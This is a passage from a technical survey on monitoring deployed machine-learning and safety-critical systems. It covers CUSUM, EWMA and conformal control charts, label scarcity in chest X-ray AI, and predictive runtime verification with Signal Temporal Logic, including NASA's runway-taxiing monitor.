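For batches of 100 and a normal rate of 1%, the limit is just under 4%, so four failures in a batch trigger an alarm. The factor 3 comes from the normal distribution, under which an unchanged process would exceed the limit about once in 740 batches. But counts of rare failures don't follow a normal distribution. An unchanged process produces four or more failures in 1.8% of batches, or one false alarm every 54 batches on average.

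**An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA)** gives recent outputs more weight than old ones:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

Here x_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. After a starting period, the limit is p₀ + L√(p₀(1 − p₀)λ/(2 − λ)), where L is usually close to 3. With p₀ = 1%, λ = 0.001 and L = 3, the limit is 1.67%. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, the expected value of z reaches this limit after about 1,100 outputs. With a larger λ, the chart detects large jumps sooner but is less sensitive to small ones.

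**A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart**, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence for a particular change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

W_t is the logarithm of the ratio between the latest result's probability at the changed rate p₁ and its probability at the normal rate p₀. For a failure it is ln(p₁/p₀), and for a success it is ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). For a measured quantity x_t with normal mean μ₀, W_t is x_t − μ₀ − K, where K is half the smallest shift that the engineers want to detect quickly (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*).

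| Chart for a normal rate of 1% | Mean outputs to a false alarm | Mean outputs to detect 2% | Mean outputs to detect 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, alarm at 4 failures in 100 | 5,400 | 710 | 100 |
| Shewhart, alarm at 6 failures in 100 | 187,000 | 6,500 | 106 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 11.5 | At least 100,000 | 2,900 | 190 |

The Shewhart chart uses only the current batch, so it detects sudden failures well but detects modest, lasting increases in the error rate poorly. When the limit is high enough to keep false alarms rare, it takes more than twice as long as the CUSUM to detect a doubling of the rate.

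### The CUSUM calculation

To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the chart adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 to the statistic for each failure and subtracts 0.0102 for each success. After an isolated failure, about 68 successes bring the statistic back to zero. Because the statistic cannot fall below zero, a long run of successes does not delay the alarm when the model gets worse.

By a general theorem about charts of this kind, the mean number of outputs until a false alarm is at least e^h, where h is the chart's limit. To make that mean at least 100,000, the engineer sets h = ln(100,000), or about 11.5.

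At a failure rate of 2%, the statistic rises by an average of

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039

per output. It therefore takes about 11.5/0.0039, or 2,900 outputs, to reach the limit. The model fails some 59 times in that period, about twice as often as it would have without the change. At 100,000 X-rays a year, detection takes 11 days.

The theorem gives only a safe minimum for the mean run to a false alarm, which a closer approximation puts in the tens of millions of outputs. Lowering the limit from 11.5 to about 5.5 would still leave roughly 100,000 outputs between false alarms, and the chart would detect the doubling after about 1,200 outputs and 24 failures. Engineers who want this faster detection should check the run lengths by simulation. The limit of 11.5 needs no such check as long as the outputs are independent and the normal rate is 1%.

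The chart also reacts to error rates it was not designed for. If the rate is above about 1.44%, the statistic tends to rise and will eventually trigger an alarm. An increase to 1.2% could go unnoticed for years, which is acceptable here because the tolerable rate is 2%.

### Severe hazards

Fifty-nine failures may be an acceptable price for finding out that a model has started to overlook minor findings. If each failure kills someone, it is not. Making failures rarer doesn't help, because the chart needs about the same number of them however rarely they occur. When failures are rare and their rate rises by a factor r, the mean number before an alarm is roughly

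h / (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

With a limit of 11.5, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 60 failures, a tripling about 27 and a tenfold increase about 8. If a system normally fails once in a million outputs, a doubling takes about 30 million outputs to detect.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that testing can't establish such a rate. A control chart can't either, because its data are the failures it is supposed to prevent. For severe hazards, engineers need a rule that checks every output and blocks the dangerous ones. They can still chart events that precede a loss, such as near misses, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest detecting as an early warning for systems that are too important to fail. In the braking car, a near miss could be any time the backup brake had to act, which happens much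 more often than a collision.

### When the true answer comes late or never

Counting failures requires knowing the true answer, or label, for each output. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 papers and report that labels are often unavailable while a system runs. The problem is worse for the X-ray model because it is designed to clear images without a radiologist. If radiologists no longer read those images, nobody notices when they would have disagreed with the model. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images.

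Checking only a sample delays detection. If radiologists re-read 5% of the 100,000 cleared X-rays, the hospital gets 5,000 labels a year. With a limit of 11.5, detecting a doubling takes 2,900 labels, or seven months, during which the model misses about 1,160 findings instead of 580. But that limit gives about one false alarm per 100,000 labels, which would now take 20 years to collect, so the hospital can use a much lower one. If it still accepts one false alarm a year, it can set the limit at about 2.7 and detect the doubling after around 500 labels, or between five and six weeks.

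Some labels arrive on their own but late, as when a patient returns after several months with a tumour that was visible on the first image. A chart of these labels lags by just as long. It also undercounts errors, because the hospital never hears about patients who go elsewhere. Checking a random sample of outputs avoids that bias.

Without labels, engineers have to chart something that tends to change when the error rate does:

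| Charted quantity | Change it may reveal | Change it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner produces different images | A new disease appears on images that otherwise look normal |
| Outputs and confidence | The model suddenly reports far fewer findings | The model makes confident errors at an unchanged rate of findings |
| Overrides by users | Doctors reject the model's advice more often | Doctors have stopped checking the advice |
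| Disagreement with a second source | A camera misses objects that a lidar detects | Fog blinds both sensors |

Each of these can also change while the error rate stays the same. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, used CUSUM charts on model outputs for each product and type of finding. A rising share of positive results signalled possible "over-finding" and a falling share "under-finding". A correct model would also report more findings during an outbreak of pneumonia, so an alarm from such a chart is a reason to collect labels before drawing conclusions about the model.

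### Charts for radiology images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and universities, tested charts of a model's inputs to detect images of a kind the model had not learned to read. A neural network turned each image into a list of features. The researchers measured how similar this list was to the average for the training images and plotted the similarity on two kinds of chart. One raised an alarm when the value was more than three standard deviations (3σ) from the normal mean. The other was a CUSUM, which they describe with common settings: an allowance K of half a standard deviation and a limit of four standard deviations.

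In one simulation, a clinic took 100 images a day for 60 days. In the first month, at most 1% of the CT images showed the body from the wrong direction. In the second, 3% to 5% did. The 3σ chart of daily averages raised a single alarm on day 37 and then returned to normal, so an operator might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke. The CUSUM detected the change within two days and stayed beyond its limit. In a similar simulation with chest X-rays, in which other kinds of images began to appear, the CUSUM detected the change in one day.

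The 3σ rule was more useful for single images. It caught 98% of the CT images taken from the wrong direction, but it also flagged about 15% of the correct ones. If 4% of a day's images were wrong, roughly four out of five flags would be false. The CUSUM works better in this case because it tracks the daily average and compares it with the normal level.

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of chart. Features from a network trained without labels detected only 1.4% of the wrong CT images, although the same type of network detected 92% of the images that were not chest X-rays. Zamzmi and colleagues also introduced X-rays of children among those of adults. The CUSUM detected this quickly, but it had already raised several false alarms, partly because an 18-year-old's chest looks much like an adult's.

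These results are good evidence that a CUSUM can detect a small, lasting change in the inputs, but they don't show that it can detect a rise in missed diagnoses, because the experiments did not measure diagnoses. There is also little evidence from routine use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice and has recently begun to monitor them more closely, partly because few accounts of practical experience exist.

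### Changing case mix and the calibration CUSUM

A hospital that starts to admit sicker patients will see more bad outcomes even if its doctors and models are as good as before. Steiner and colleagues solved this problem for surgery in 2000 with a risk-adjusted CUSUM, in which the score for each result depends on how likely it was for that patient. Let p be the predicted probability of a bad outcome and δ the factor by which its odds would have to rise to cause concern. The scores are

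bad outcome: ln(δ / (1 − p + δp))
good outcome: ln(1 / (1 − p + δp))

With δ = 2, the death of a patient whose predicted risk was 1% adds 0.68, and survival subtracts 0.01. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, death adds only 0.43 and survival subtracts 0.26. A ward full of high-risk patients therefore doesn't set off the alarm as long as they die no more often than predicted.

The adjustment depends on how accurate the predicted risks are. The FAMOS charts adjusted for age and sex, which may not account for all the differences between patients, according to the study. If the missing factor is smoking, for example, a new clinic for smokers could still cause a false alarm.

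Franck and colleagues extend Steiner's chart to check whether a model's probabilities are still correct. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%, the event happens in 20%. They describe a loss of calibration with two numbers:

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the model's probability and g(p) is the true probability. When δ and γ are both 1, they are equal. A δ of 2 means the odds of the event are twice what the model predicts. A γ below 1 means the model is overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0 and 1. The CUSUM adds up how much better g(p) fits the outcomes than p does. When γ = 1 and the CUSUM is updated after each case, it is Steiner's chart.

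The scores now vary from case to case, so a fixed limit would make false alarms more likely at some times than at others. Franck and colleagues instead calculate a new limit at every step. They simulate thousands of outcomes, assuming the predictions are right, and set the limit so that a chosen share of the simulated charts exceed it. With a share of 1 in 200, a false alarm should occur after 200 steps on average, and in their tests the average was between 205 and 234. When they doubled or halved δ or γ, the charts raised an alarm after 14 to 43 steps on average, depending on the change and the number of cases per step.

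They also trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals in small photographs. Its raw confidence scores were badly calibrated. By their fitted formula, a score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponded to a true probability of about 66%. They corrected the scores, but left all birds and aeroplanes out of both the training and the correction. The chart gave no alarm over 3,500 images of other subjects. Birds and aeroplanes then made up half of the images, and the chart gave an alarm after 33 of them. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that detection would take longer if new subjects arrived gradually.

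Four versions of the chart, each designed to detect a different kind of miscalibration, ran on the same images, and two never detected the problem. Engineers who don't know how a model will go wrong therefore need several charts. They also need the true outcome for every prediction, so this method does not solve the problem of missing labels.

### Limits that don't assume a normal distribution

Textbook control limits require a known mean and spread for normal operation. In practice, engineers estimate both from a limited sample, and the data may be far from normally distributed.

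*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) shows that setting a control limit from a limited sample can cause far more false alarms than intended. The paper's chart is an EWMA of the direction in which each new observation would push the model's parameters. These pushes roughly cancel out if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. An older method fits the model to half of the data and sets the control limit from the other half. With 2,000 observations and an intended false-alarm rate of 0.1% at each step, this method's actual rate rose above 6%.

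Wu and Apley use the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data. They refit the model to each sample and simulate future charts with the observations that the sample left out. The spread of the results shows how much the limit must allow for uncertainty in the model and variation in the data. They also correct for the small number of left-out observations, which would otherwise make the limit much too high. Their false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.1%. In a typical run, a simulated relation changed slightly at observation 201 and the chart detected the change at observation 258. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a hospital could not use it on a vendor's product that hides them. It also does not work directly for models built from decision trees.

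Burger sets control limits using conformal prediction instead of assuming a normal distribution. The engineer collects n observations from a period when the process was working properly and calculates how far each one lies from the median. For a false-alarm rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Matching the 0.27% false-alarm rate of ordinary 3σ limits takes at least 370 observations, because with fewer, k is larger than n. Burger reports that the chart was more sensitive to shifts than a Shewhart chart on both normal and strongly skewed data, but all the data were simulated.

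The guarantee applies to each observation separately, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms a year for a model with 100,000 outputs a year. To monitor a busy system, engineers need a method that accumulates evidence across observations, such as the CUSUM.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, accumulate it by betting. For each new case they calculate a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of cases so far in which the model's error was at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next p-value will be high or low. Each bet multiplies the money by

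1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on low values and 1 for a bet on high ones. The bettor can't expect to gain anything while the p-values are evenly spread. But if the model's errors grow and every p-value is 0.25, 21 bets on low values multiply the money by more than 100.

If nothing changes, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. An engineer who can tolerate a probability α of ever raising a false alarm can therefore set the limit at 1/α. For a system that runs for years, fixing the average run length is often more practical, and the limit is then the required run length. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) covers both cases. The CUSUM limit of ln(100,000) follows the same principle on a logarithmic scale.

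WATCH is also designed to ignore harmless changes. Suppose a model that predicts sepsis starts to receive more young patients, for whom its predictions are accurate. An ordinary chart would raise an alarm because the data have changed. WATCH uses a second chart, of the inputs alone, to detect the change, and then gives more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new patients. If the errors are normal for such patients, the main chart does not raise an alarm. In a test on medical spending data, the ordinary method raised needless alarms after a harmless change and WATCH did not.

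The two charts together help diagnose the cause. If both signal, the inputs have changed so much that the model no longer performs well. If only the main chart signals, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as it would if a new infection was unusually severe in children.

| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Older method, same condition | WATCH, run length of 20,000 | Older method, same condition |
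|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The numbers are the mean number of observations needed to detect a harmful change. WATCH was more than three times as fast as a method that tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true value, but only under the stricter condition on false alarms. With a fixed run length, the advantage was small on one dataset and absent on another. Betting without the adjustment for harmless changes was equally fast, so the adjustment reduces needless alarms but does not speed up detection.

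### Correlated outputs, bad baselines and too many charts

The CUSUM calculations treat outputs as independent, but consecutive camera images are strongly correlated. A chart designed to detect a rise in the braking car's miss rate from 5% to 12% adds ln(12/5) = 0.875 for each missed image. Fourteen misses in a row exceed a limit of 11.5, which takes 1.4 seconds at ten images a second. A single pedestrian in dark clothing could therefore set off the alarm even though the overall miss rate has not changed.

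The simplest remedy is to count encounters instead of images, with one result for each pedestrian. If the errors also depend on longer-lasting conditions, such as a week of fog, the engineer can build many artificial histories from whole recorded days or weeks and choose a limit that gives the required run length on them. Both remedies slow detection, because a thousand images of one pedestrian contain much less information than one image each of a thousand pedestrians.

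Distribution-free methods also have this problem. The first four versions of the WATCH paper overstated their theorem, and Prinster and colleagues published a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem holds only if each new observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Video violates this condition because each image resembles the one before it.

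A bad baseline is more dangerous, because the chart then raises too few alarms. If a model already misses 4% of findings when monitoring starts and the engineers treat that rate as normal, the chart can run for years without an alarm even though the stakeholders allow only 2%. Burger warns that the guarantees of conformal charts also fail if the process was already faulty when the engineers collected the first data. The baseline must therefore come from the hazard analysis, or from a test showing that the model meets the limit set there. For example, if radiologists find 10 missed findings in 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the true rate is below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, and monitoring can start.

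The baseline should then stay fixed. Franck and colleagues note that software for detecting drift often compares new data with the average of all data so far, including the latest. If a model gets worse slowly, that average gets worse too, and the chart understates the deterioration.

Too many charts, however, produce too many false alarms. Five products with ten types of finding each need 50 charts, and if each chart raises one false alarm a year, the staff get almost one a week and may soon stop investigating. To keep the total to one false alarm a year, each chart needs a run length 50 times as long. This adds ln 50 = 3.9 to the CUSUM limit and about 1,000 outputs to the time needed to detect a doubling of the error rate, which is a moderate delay. Merging the charts would add less delay but could hide a failure in a small group of patients, much as the overall success rate hid the missed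 critical alarms in Lanotte's simulation.

The same arithmetic applies when a single input undergoes several tests. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) compares camera images of traffic signs with training images, testing red, green and blue separately. It treats an image as unreliable if the p-value for any of the three colours is 0.01 or less. Up to 3% of ordinary images could therefore fail by chance. A threshold of 0.0033 for each colour would reduce this to at most 1%.

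### After an alarm

An alarm means that the evidence for a change has passed the limit, but the cause is still unknown. The first step is to reduce the danger while people look for the cause. In the traffic-sign system, which adapts the speed of a convoy of automated vehicles, the vehicle switches to a simpler cruise control when an image is unreliable. For the X-ray model, radiologists could go back to reading every image until they know more. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists no longer has this option, so hospitals have to plan the fallback before they deploy the model.

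Next, the staff should check whether the labels and data are sound, and estimate when the change began. The last time the CUSUM was at zero is a good estimate. They can then look for something that happened around that date, such as a new scanner, a software update or a different group of patients.

This only works if the data still exist, so the retention period has to be longer than the expected detection time. The FAMOS system deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the study lost the input and output monitoring data from its second site because the researchers extracted them too late. With the same 30-day limit, a chart that takes seven months to detect a change, as in the example with a 5% sample and a high limit, would signal after the data from the start of the change had been deleted.

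Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating the model on recent data and resetting the chart, because this leaves the cause unknown. In their experiment, recalibration might have restored the average probabilities, but the network would still not have learned to recognize birds. Once the engineers have found and corrected the cause, they should test the new error rate against the tolerable one before restarting the chart.

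Some of these steps are legal duties. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain non-serious incidents and expected side effects, if these could change the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers must specify in advance how they will identify such an increase, and a control chart is one way to do so. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, but it does not prescribe a statistical method.

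The US FDA's medical device reporting rules concern single events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues that such reports are probably not enough to monitor a model that works without a radiologist, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

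## Combining temporal rules with statistics

The rule "at most 1% of the last 1,000 outputs fail" limits an error rate within a window. Because STL can't count, a formula can express this limit only by spelling out the combinations of failures that would break it. This works for small numbers. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, suggests a limit of three brief deviations in 20 seconds for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, and calls this "a discrete form of specifying error rates". At one sample a second, the four deviations that would break this limit can fall within 20 samples in 4,845 ways. The eleven failures that would break the 1% limit can fall among 1,000 outputs in about 2.4 × 10²⁵ ways. A formula that reuses its own parts can be far shorter, but an ordinary counter is simpler.

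Robustness has a similar limitation. It depends on the worst moment of a trace, so a single glitch and repeated violations can have the same robustness, as *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) points out. The paper adds an operator to STL for cumulative conditions, such as a limit on the total time a signal spends out of range.

### Three ways to limit a rate

Some temporal logics include aggregation (sums, averages, minimums and maximums). MonPoly, a tool that evaluates such formulas on event logs, can also group the results, so a single formula could limit the failure rate of each scanner in a hospital over the last day. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) reports that MonPoly's formulas were much shorter and easier to maintain than the equivalent database queries.

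Stream languages such as LOLA define new signals by arithmetic on existing ones. Let fail be 1 when an output fails and 0 otherwise. The number of failures among the last 1,000 outputs is then

count_t = count_{t−1} + fail_t − fail_{t−1000}

and the rule is count ≤ 10. The monitor has to remember only the last 1,000 results, which fit into 125 bytes.

Either way, the monitor checks the observed share of failures, which differs from the underlying rate by chance. If a model fails 1% of the time, about 42% of windows of 1,000 outputs contain more than ten failures. Even at half that rate, slightly more than 1% of windows break the rule. The engineer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept, as with any control chart.

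The third option is to use an ordinary formula to check timing and decide whether each output or episode failed, then feed the verdicts into a CUSUM chart to monitor the failure rate. This requires no new logic, and engineers can test the formula and the chart separately.

### Charting the margin of each braking episode

A chart can also use robustness instead of verdicts, so it can react to a shrinking margin before the system breaks a rule. It needs a separate robustness value for each episode, because a standard online monitor can miss violations after the first. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives the example of an engine model that broke its rule shortly after time 15, recovered at about 17 and broke the rule four more times. The monitor detected the first violation, but its output then stayed constant.

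In the braking rule G(c < 1.5 → F[0, 0.3] (a ≥ 6)), whose numbers are invented, c is the time to collision in seconds and a is the deceleration. An episode begins when c drops below 1.5. Its value is the robustness of the response, which is the highest deceleration in the next 0.3 seconds minus 6. The robustness of the whole formula would also depend on moments just before the episode, when the rule did not yet require braking.

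Suppose that with good brakes these values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An EWMA, the moving average that gives recent values more weight, with a weight of 0.2 then has the limits

0.5 ± 3 × 0.1 × √(0.2 / 1.8) = 0.4 and 0.6

Now the brake pads wear, and the mean falls to 0.3.

| Episodes since the change | Expected robustness | Expected EWMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
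| 1 | 0.3 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.382 |

The expected EWMA crosses the lower limit at the fourth episode, although the car is still braking harder than the rule requires. In a real series the alarm could come somewhat earlier or later. If the values follow a normal distribution, only about one episode in 740 would violate the rule after the change, so a chart of verdicts would probably show no failure for hundreds of episodes.

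A chart this sensitive reacts to anything that affects braking. A wet week or a heavy load could lower the mean without any fault in the car. Episodes are also rare, so a car that brakes this hard ten times a year needs almost five months to produce four of them, and pooling data from a whole fleet could hide one car with worn brakes. The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption because robustness is computed from minimums and maximums, so the distribution-free limits described for control charts would be safer. A value above 0.6 is also worth checking, since the deceleration sensor may be reading too high.

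No published system seems to chart STL robustness in this way. The closest work tracks other quantities. *Monitoring Software Reliability using Statistical Process control* (2011) applies a control chart to the times between software failures, so it has no data until failures happen. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) uses a statistical test to compare two neighbouring windows of recorded process runs, and reports a change only after several significant results in a row. It detects changes in which kinds of run are common, but doesn't measure how close any run came to breaking a rule. The parts of a robustness chart are well understood, but nobody seems to have measured its false alarms on a real system.

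### Predicting robustness with an error bound

Charts are used to detect changes across many episodes, but a monitor may also have to evaluate an episode before it ends. In the braking example, a known limit on how fast the brakes can act made it possible to predict a late response. For systems without such a limit, a neural network can predict the rest of the trace, but the monitor then needs an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be.

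Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, calculate an error bound from past traces:

1. They train a network on one set of traces to predict how a trace continues after time t.
2. They take K other traces, called calibration traces, and let the network predict the rest of each one.
3. For each calibration trace they calculate R = ρ(predicted) − ρ(true), where ρ is the robustness of the rule. A positive R means the prediction was too optimistic.
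4. As with Burger's control limits, they choose the p-th smallest of these errors as the bound C, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and δ is the permitted probability of error.

During operation, the monitor subtracts C from the predicted robustness. The true robustness is at least as high as the result with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

P(ρ(true) ≥ ρ(predicted) − C) ≥ 1 − δ

If the predicted robustness minus C is positive, the monitor can report with confidence 1 − δ that the system will satisfy the rule. With 200 calibration traces and δ = 5%, C is the 191st smallest error. Suppose C is 0.3. A predicted robustness of 0.5 then gives a positive result, 0.2, while a predicted robustness of 0.2 gives −0.1. A negative result means only that the monitor can't rule out a violation at that confidence, even if a violation is unlikely.

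The guarantee is an average over all runs and all possible sets of calibration traces, not just over the runs that the monitor reports as "safe". If the monitor reports "safe" in only 100 of 1,000 runs, up to 50 of those could violate the rule without contradicting a 95% guarantee. The guarantee also applies to only one check at one chosen time, so a monitor that repeats the check ten times a second is more likely to be wrong at least once during a drive.

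Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that has to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. They used 1,520 traces for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ set to 5%. The true robustness was above the calculated minimum in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the guaranteed 95%. They also report that a positive calculated minimum implied satisfaction of the rule in all 100 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the implication is automatically true for any run in which the minimum was not positive.

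They then monitored two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA. One rule required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first 10 seconds, and the error bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. A second rule required the car to settle back near the centre after straying. The same prediction network served both rules. When a rule changes, the engineer has to recalculate C from the calibration traces but not retrain the network.

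A variant of the method sets an error bound for the system's state at each future step, then calculates the worst robustness compatible with these bounds. An engineer can then see which part of the rule is at risk. But the variant has to divide δ among all the steps, so it needs far more data. With δ = 5%, the direct method needs at least 19 calibration traces, while the variant needs 3,999 for a prediction of 200 steps. Lindemann and colleagues had enough data to use the variant for the aircraft but not for the car.

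### When live traces differ from the calibration traces

All of this assumes that calibration and live traces come independently from the same distribution. A simulator can produce thousands of traces, but a real car has different tyres, and real drivers may behave differently from simulated ones. C may then be too small, in which case the monitor will report "safe" too often.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace this assumption with a weaker one, that the two distributions differ by at most a known amount ε. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, the method comes down to choosing a larger error as the bound:

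p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated F-16 whose altitude readings have a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in operation. They aimed for a guarantee of 80% and set ε to 0.142. With 2,000 calibration traces, the adjustment moves the bound from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. In 50 repetitions, each with 100 test traces, only the adjusted bound reached the required 80%. They describe this as a simple academic example, and they themselves created the difference between the distributions.

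On a real system ε is usually unknown. Estimating it requires traces from real operation, which may be scarce when engineers need the monitor most. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious, but the guarantee then depends on the chosen value being at least as large as the true distance. Once ε reaches δ, p is larger than the number of calibration traces and no finite bound exists. The method therefore can't give a 95% guarantee when the total variation distance is 5% or more, however many simulated traces the engineers collect.

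### Confidence levels inside the formula

Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty (STL-U) puts the uncertainty of a prediction into the predicates. The formula

G[0, 3] (BG₉₀% > 70)

concerns a patient's blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre over the next three hours. At each moment the prediction is a range of values, and 90% is the confidence level of that range. The prediction strongly satisfies the formula if every value in every range is above 70, and weakly satisfies it if at least one trace through the ranges stays above 70.

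*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends STL-U with robustness. Suppose the predicted blood glucose range is 60 to 80 at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one. Measured from a lower limit of 70, the margins are −10 to 10 and −30 to −5. For an "always" rule, the monitor takes the lowest lower end and the lowest upper end, which gives −30 to −5. The patient is therefore heading for low blood glucose even in the best case within the ranges. If the result had been −10 to 10, the prediction would have satisfied the rule weakly but not strongly.

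To get the ranges, Dong and colleagues run a neural network 30 times, randomly switching off some of its connections each time. They fit a normal distribution to the 30 predictions at each step. How they switch off connections affects the width of the ranges, so they choose the settings that best predict whether patients in a separate data set satisfy the rule.

The confidence level in STL-U has a weaker basis than the one from conformal prediction. It reflects how much the network's predictions vary, and a network can be consistently wrong. It also applies to each moment separately. If ten successive ranges each have a 95% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

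Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on 30 simulated diabetes patients, with predictions up to 30 minutes ahead. They compared it with an ordinary STL monitor that checked only the average prediction.

| Patients | Warning time, average only | Warning time, STL-U | F1, average only | F1, STL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 |
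| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The F1 scores are for predicting that a patient will satisfy the rule, so they can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' scores for detecting hazards. The earlier warnings are unsurprising, because the edge of a range reaches the limit before the average does. However, overall accuracy fell for adolescents. Dong and colleagues suggest that the adolescents' more variable glucose made prediction harder.

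The monitor could also adjust the insulin. If the worst predicted glucose value was below 50, the controller stopped the steady background dose, and for milder predicted lows it reduced that dose by 20%. Over seven simulated days, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. The number of hazards also fell in each group, but the reduction was statistically significant only for adults. The children's glucose was still too low 19% of the time. About 20 minutes' warning is enough time to eat something, but it is short for correcting glucose with insulin, which acts slowly.

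### Filling gaps in a recorded trace

Uncertainty can also affect the past. A log may have noisy readings and missing entries, so that many different histories are compatible with it. Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, simulate the system repeatedly and keep only the runs that pass through every recorded range. If one of these runs is unsafe, their monitor reports it. If K runs in a row are safe, the monitor concludes that a random run compatible with the log is safe with a probability of at least c. The strength of the evidence for this conclusion is

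B = (1 − c^(K+1)) / c^(K+1)

With c = 99% and the B of 100,000 that Ghosh and André suggest, the monitor has to find 1,145 safe runs and no unsafe one. The method worked on three systems, one with a neural-network controller, in under 250 seconds each. An unsafe run shows that the log does not exclude a violation. They treat it as proof that the system is unsafe, but the real system may have taken a different path between two log entries. The calculation also depends on the simulator and on their assumption that all runs compatible with the log are equally likely.

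### NASA's runway monitor

Statistics can also supply the limits in a temporal rule before the system operates. NASA researchers did this in a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis down the centre of a runway. A camera on the wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the runway's. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the first version of the monitor, which He and colleagues published in 2022. Both studies used a flight simulator.

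The SYSAI tool explores the system's behaviour at design time. Each simulated taxi run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions is impossible. SYSAI builds a statistical model from the runs so far and uses it to choose further runs, mainly along the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Engineers then copy the boundaries into rules for R2U2, a monitor that evaluates temporal formulas on board. If the system breaks a rule, R2U2 can switch to a second neural network or to a simpler fallback.

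| Rule | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| The starting position and heading lie within the region that SYSAI found safe | The aircraft later strays too far from the centreline |
| The aircraft is not far to the right and pointing further right for 10 seconds | It leaves the runway |
| The network's outputs neither stay constant for long nor jump | The network is stuck or erratic |
| The distance from the centreline does not oscillate | The aircraft weaves or vibrates |
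| The local time is between 9:00 and 14:30 | Shadows or poor light mislead the network |
| If dirt covers a sensitive part of the image, the second network takes over | The first network misreads the image |
| The monitor does not switch back and forth too often | The switching itself disturbs the aircraft |

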